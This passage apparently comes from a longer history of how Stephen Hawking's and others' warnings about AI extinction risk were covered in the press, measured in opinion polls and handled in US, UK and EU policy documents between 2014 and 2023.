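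*An Industry-Led Debate*, by Brennen and Nielsen, also found that right-leaning outlets emphasised economics and geopolitics, while left-leaning ones emphasised ethics and discrimination. Neither group had made existential risk a distinctive focus.

These counts and Galanos's account can both be right, although they seem to conflict. Dandurand and colleagues complain that computer scientists are "overwhelmingly present" in AI news in general, while Galanos complains that they are missing from the debate about existential threats. Reporters called computer scientists about product releases, but they had Hawking and Musk to say that AI might end the world.

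Even in ordinary AI news, reporters drew on very few researchers. The Reuters Institute's *Industry, Experts, or Industry Experts?* (2019) searched 114 news outlets for the names of the 150 most-cited academic AI specialists in Britain and the 150 most-cited in the United States. In each country, ten people received at least 70% of the mentions, and more than half of the researchers had none. Researchers' academic citation counts had no measurable relation to how often the press mentioned them.

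Links with companies mattered far more. In the study's model, researchers with a position in industry had on average about 35 times as many mentions in Britain as those without one, and about 21 times as many in the United States, though these estimates are very uncertain. This complicates the "not an AI expert" objection, because a journalist who phoned a well-known AI researcher instead of quoting Hawking would often have reached someone whose employer was selling AI.

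None of these studies can measure how much a mention influenced readers. A reader may remember one sentence from Stephen Hawking and forget 500 quotations from a computer scientist.

### The sentence that kept coming back

In December 2014, Hawking told the BBC that full AI could spell the end of the human race. The World Economic Forum noted that month that comments by Musk and Hawking, together with Bostrom's book, had the media "buzzing". Hawking's remark has been quoted for an unusually long time. The New York Post repeated it in May 2023, around the time Hinton left Google and five years after Hawking's death, and campaign groups still quote it.

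British journalists interviewed by the Reuters Institute give part of the explanation. Reporters under pressure to publish quickly go back to names that have worked before. Some reuse quotations from other outlets, which one tabloid reporter described as "bridging the line with stealing". A short, frightening sentence from a famous person suits this way of working better than Hawking's longer and more careful answers on Reddit, which are much harder to fit into a headline.

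Repetition of this kind keeps an idea in circulation but does not update it. In 2023, Hinton and Bengio could tell interviewers what they had seen in recent systems that changed their minds. Hawking's sentence still reflected the AI of 2014, when the system he was using was a program that predicted his next word.

Some people objected to the attention itself. Charles Seife, a journalism professor at New York University, argued in the 2021 biography *Hawking Hawking* that Hawking's celebrity far exceeded his standing as a physicist, and that the public treated his pronouncements on all sorts of subjects as scientifically authoritative. This criticism fits the coverage of the op-ed very well, but it fits his Reddit answers less well because he gave his reasons in them.

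In January 2016 the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a Washington think tank, gave its annual "Luddite Award" for 2015 to "alarmists" who predicted an AI apocalypse, and singled out Musk and Hawking. The original Luddites were English textile workers who smashed machines. The name was a strange one for Hawking, who spoke through a computer and had praised its AI software, and for Musk, who funded a large programme of AI research. But the award does show that some supporters of the technology took the warnings as an attack on AI, although Hawking and his co-authors had asked for research into the risks.

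### What the public thought

The best evidence would be a poll that asked the same question shortly before and after 2014. Fast and Horvitz wrote in 2016 that polls about AI were recent and that nobody had repeated them. They nevertheless said that two such polls showed "increasing existential fear", although a poll conducted only once can't show an increase.

The closest evidence on public opinion comes from Eurobarometer, the European Union's regular opinion survey, though it asked about robots. In 2012, 70% of Europeans had a positive view of them. This fell to 64% by the end of 2014 and was 61% in 2017, when the question also covered AI. The timing fits the warnings, but the figures don't separate people who feared losing their jobs to robots from people who feared extinction.

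Polls that did ask about humanity's survival began after the op-ed:

| Poll | What people were answering | Result |
|---|---|---|
| British Science Association, 2015–16 | Whether the rise of AI is a threat to humanity | About one in three said yes |
| Monmouth University, US, 2015 | How worried they were that AI could threaten the existence of the human race | 44% very or somewhat worried |
| Zhang and Dafoe, US, 2018 | What the overall effect of high-level machine intelligence would be | 12% chose "extremely bad, possibly human extinction" |
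| Monmouth University, US, early 2023 | The same question as in 2015 | 55% very or somewhat worried |
| Reuters/Ipsos, US, May 2023 | Whether AI poses risks to humanity | 61% agreed, 22% disagreed |

The results depend heavily on the wording. It is easy to agree that AI "could" threaten humanity, because "could" covers even remote possibilities. When Baobao Zhang and Allan Dafoe asked 2,000 Americans to choose one outcome from a range, far fewer picked the worst. Most of the difference between the 12% from 2018 and the 61% from 2023 may therefore come from the question rather than from a fivefold increase in fear.

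The two Monmouth polls are the most useful because they used the same question. Worry rose by 11 percentage points in the eight years between them. Hawking's warnings came early in that period, and the first poll was taken too late to measure the effect of the op-ed. The second was taken about two months after OpenAI released ChatGPT, which let millions of people talk to an AI system for the first time and very likely affected the result.

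The warnings may well have made Americans and Britons more worried in 2014 and 2015, but the polls can't show it. By 2015, a large minority in both countries said when polled that AI might threaten humanity.

By 2023 the idea was at least respectable enough for a psychologist at Canada's defence research agency to open a paper with it. Mandel (2023) began *Artificial General Intelligence, Existential Risk, and Human Risk Perception* by saying that AI was projected to reach human-level intelligence within roughly two decades and that many experts expected it to go far beyond that soon afterwards.

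### Does it matter who gives the warning?

Hawking's usefulness to the cause rested on the assumption that people take a warning more seriously when somebody famous gives it. The campaign group ControlAI, which lobbies British politicians, has some practical experience of this. Its *What We Learned from Briefing 70+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI* advises briefers not to start with stories of AI escaping human control, because they can seem abrupt. It suggests beginning with the 2023 statement on extinction and then handing over the list of people who signed it.

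The briefer explains who Hinton and Bengio are and points out the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. The politician reads down the page and sometimes remarks, "Oh, there's even Bill Gates." According to ControlAI, the politician is then no longer hearing the claim only from a stranger.

The story is believable, and slightly discouraging for anyone who hoped that the right credentials would be enough to persuade politicians. The briefer has just explained who the two most relevant scientists on the list are, and the politician notices Gates, a famous businessman. Gates is on the list for much the same reason that Hawking was on the op-ed. But ControlAI is judging its own success at persuading these politicians, and a politician who looks impressed in a meeting may do nothing afterwards.

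A better experiment would give randomly chosen groups the same warning under different names, such as Hawking's, Russell's and nobody's. If Hawking's group ended up more worried than Russell's, fame would have counted for more than expertise. Hoes and Gilardi's experiments compared messages but not the people delivering them. The Existential Risk Observatory, a Dutch non-profit, has tested news articles and videos by asking people, before and after they saw one, what might cause human extinction. More people named AI afterwards.

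That result shows that coverage can make people think of the idea, at least for a few minutes, but not that they believe it a month later. Articles and videos differ in their arguments and images as well as in whom they quote, so tests like these can't show whether a physicist persuades people better than an AI researcher.

### What governments did with the warnings

The European Parliament's resolution on laws for robots is the clearest example of how a warning fared in an official document, because the draft can be compared with the final text. Mady Delvaux, a member from Luxembourg, presented the draft in May 2016. It said that AI might surpass human intellectual capacity within a few decades, and that if people failed to prepare, this could threaten their ability to control their own creation and even "to ensure the survival of the species".

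When the European Parliament adopted the resolution in February 2017, it kept only the possibility that AI could surpass human intellectual capacity "in the long-term". It removed the draft's references to a timescale of a few decades and to the survival of the species. Most of the resolution dealt with practical matters, such as who should pay when a robot injures someone.

The passage dropped from the draft closely resembles the op-ed, but it could just as easily have come from Bostrom, or from Good through anyone who had read him. The resolution also begins with Frankenstein's monster, Pygmalion, the golem of Prague and Karel Čapek's robots, so European politicians evidently had sources other than a cosmologist for the idea that a creation might turn on its maker.

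In the United States, the White House's October 2016 report on the future of AI described the idea of an intelligence explosion and the fear that people might lose control. It accepted the view, which it attributed to private-sector experts, that general AI was at least decades away, and concluded that long-term concerns about superintelligence "should have little impact on current policy."

The report argued for this partly on the grounds that the danger was distant, but its better argument was that the government should adopt almost exactly the same near-term policies whether or not the fears were justified. Working on the safety and security problems of existing systems would build the skills needed for worse ones later. This is a reasonable answer to an op-ed that had proposed no specific policy, but it works only if the worse problems resemble the earlier ones and arrive slowly enough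 for people to use what they have learned. Both conditions might fail in an intelligence explosion, which the report had just described.

As a precaution, the White House still recommended that the government watch for milestones in AI and that companies tell the government when they expected to reach one. A research plan published alongside the report went further, discussing systems that might improve their own software and calling for research on how to monitor them, confine them and get them to learn human values. These topics are close to those that Tegmark's institute had begun funding the year before. Someone in the government was taking the long-term problem seriously as a subject for research, as the op-ed had urged.

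It's also hard to say that experts were absent from this process, since Ed Felten, a Princeton computer scientist then working at the White House, helped to lead it. Felten specialized in computer security, though, so he might not count as an expert by the strict definition in Galanos. That July the White House had also co-hosted a symposium with New York University on the social effects of AI. Two of its organizers, Kate Crawford of Microsoft and Meredith Whittaker of Google, went on to found the AI Now Institute, which studies questions such as whether the data behind AI systems misrepresents particular groups. Some of the official attention to AI in those years therefore went to people who thought talk of extinction was beside the point.

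Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist who studied bias in AI, had expressed that view after a large AI conference in 2016, where she counted six Black people among an estimated 8,500 attendees. "I'm not worried about machines taking over the world," she wrote. She was worried about "groupthink, insularity and arrogance in the AI community." Governments found her kind of warning easier to act on than Hawking's because people can already test face-recognition programs for bias.

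The British House of Commons science committee published a report in the same month as the White House. The committee described existing AI systems as having narrow and specific abilities, and concentrated on jobs, bias, privacy, and how to make automated decisions open to scrutiny. Its members thought it was too soon to regulate the whole field but wanted careful study of the ethical and legal questions to begin immediately. They recommended a standing commission on AI, based at the Alan Turing Institute in London. The government later created a centre for data ethics instead.

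In April 2018, a month after Hawking's death, a House of Lords committee published a much longer report. The committee objected that popular culture had led people to picture AI as a humanoid robot, possibly a murderous one, when the reality was more complicated and more mundane. It had received more than 200 written submissions, many from people who worked on AI, so the complaint about missing experts applies poorly here. It proposed five principles for an AI code, the last of which was that nobody should ever give AI the autonomous power "to hurt, destroy or deceive human beings".

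That principle is closer to Wilczek's fear of military machines than to Hawking's fear of a superintelligence with the wrong goals. Legislators could picture the danger of autonomous weapons, and existing institutions already knew how to discuss it. All these documents recommended more action the nearer a risk was to the present.

The British government's position changed before public attention did. In its national AI strategy of September 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT, the government said that it took the long-term risk of "non-aligned Artificial General Intelligence" seriously. "Non-aligned" is the vocabulary of Bostrom and Russell, not of Hawking's interviews. By then, research centres on the subject had existed in Oxford and Cambridge for years, and their staff often advised officials. If the physicists influenced the government's statement, it was probably through the institutions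 they had lent their names to.

Rees had less need of press coverage than any of the others because he could take part in making policy himself. He sat on a House of Lords committee on extreme risks, which in December 2021 urged the government to prepare better for many kinds of disaster. This fit his long-standing view that AI was one danger among several.

Governments did not speak of extinction from AI until 2023. That September, Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, read out the Center for AI Safety's one-sentence statement in her annual address to the European Parliament. Rees and Tegmark had both signed it, but she introduced it as a warning from leading AI developers, academics and experts. In November, 28 countries and the European Union met at Bletchley Park and signed a declaration that the most capable AI models might cause "serious, even catastrophic,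 harm".
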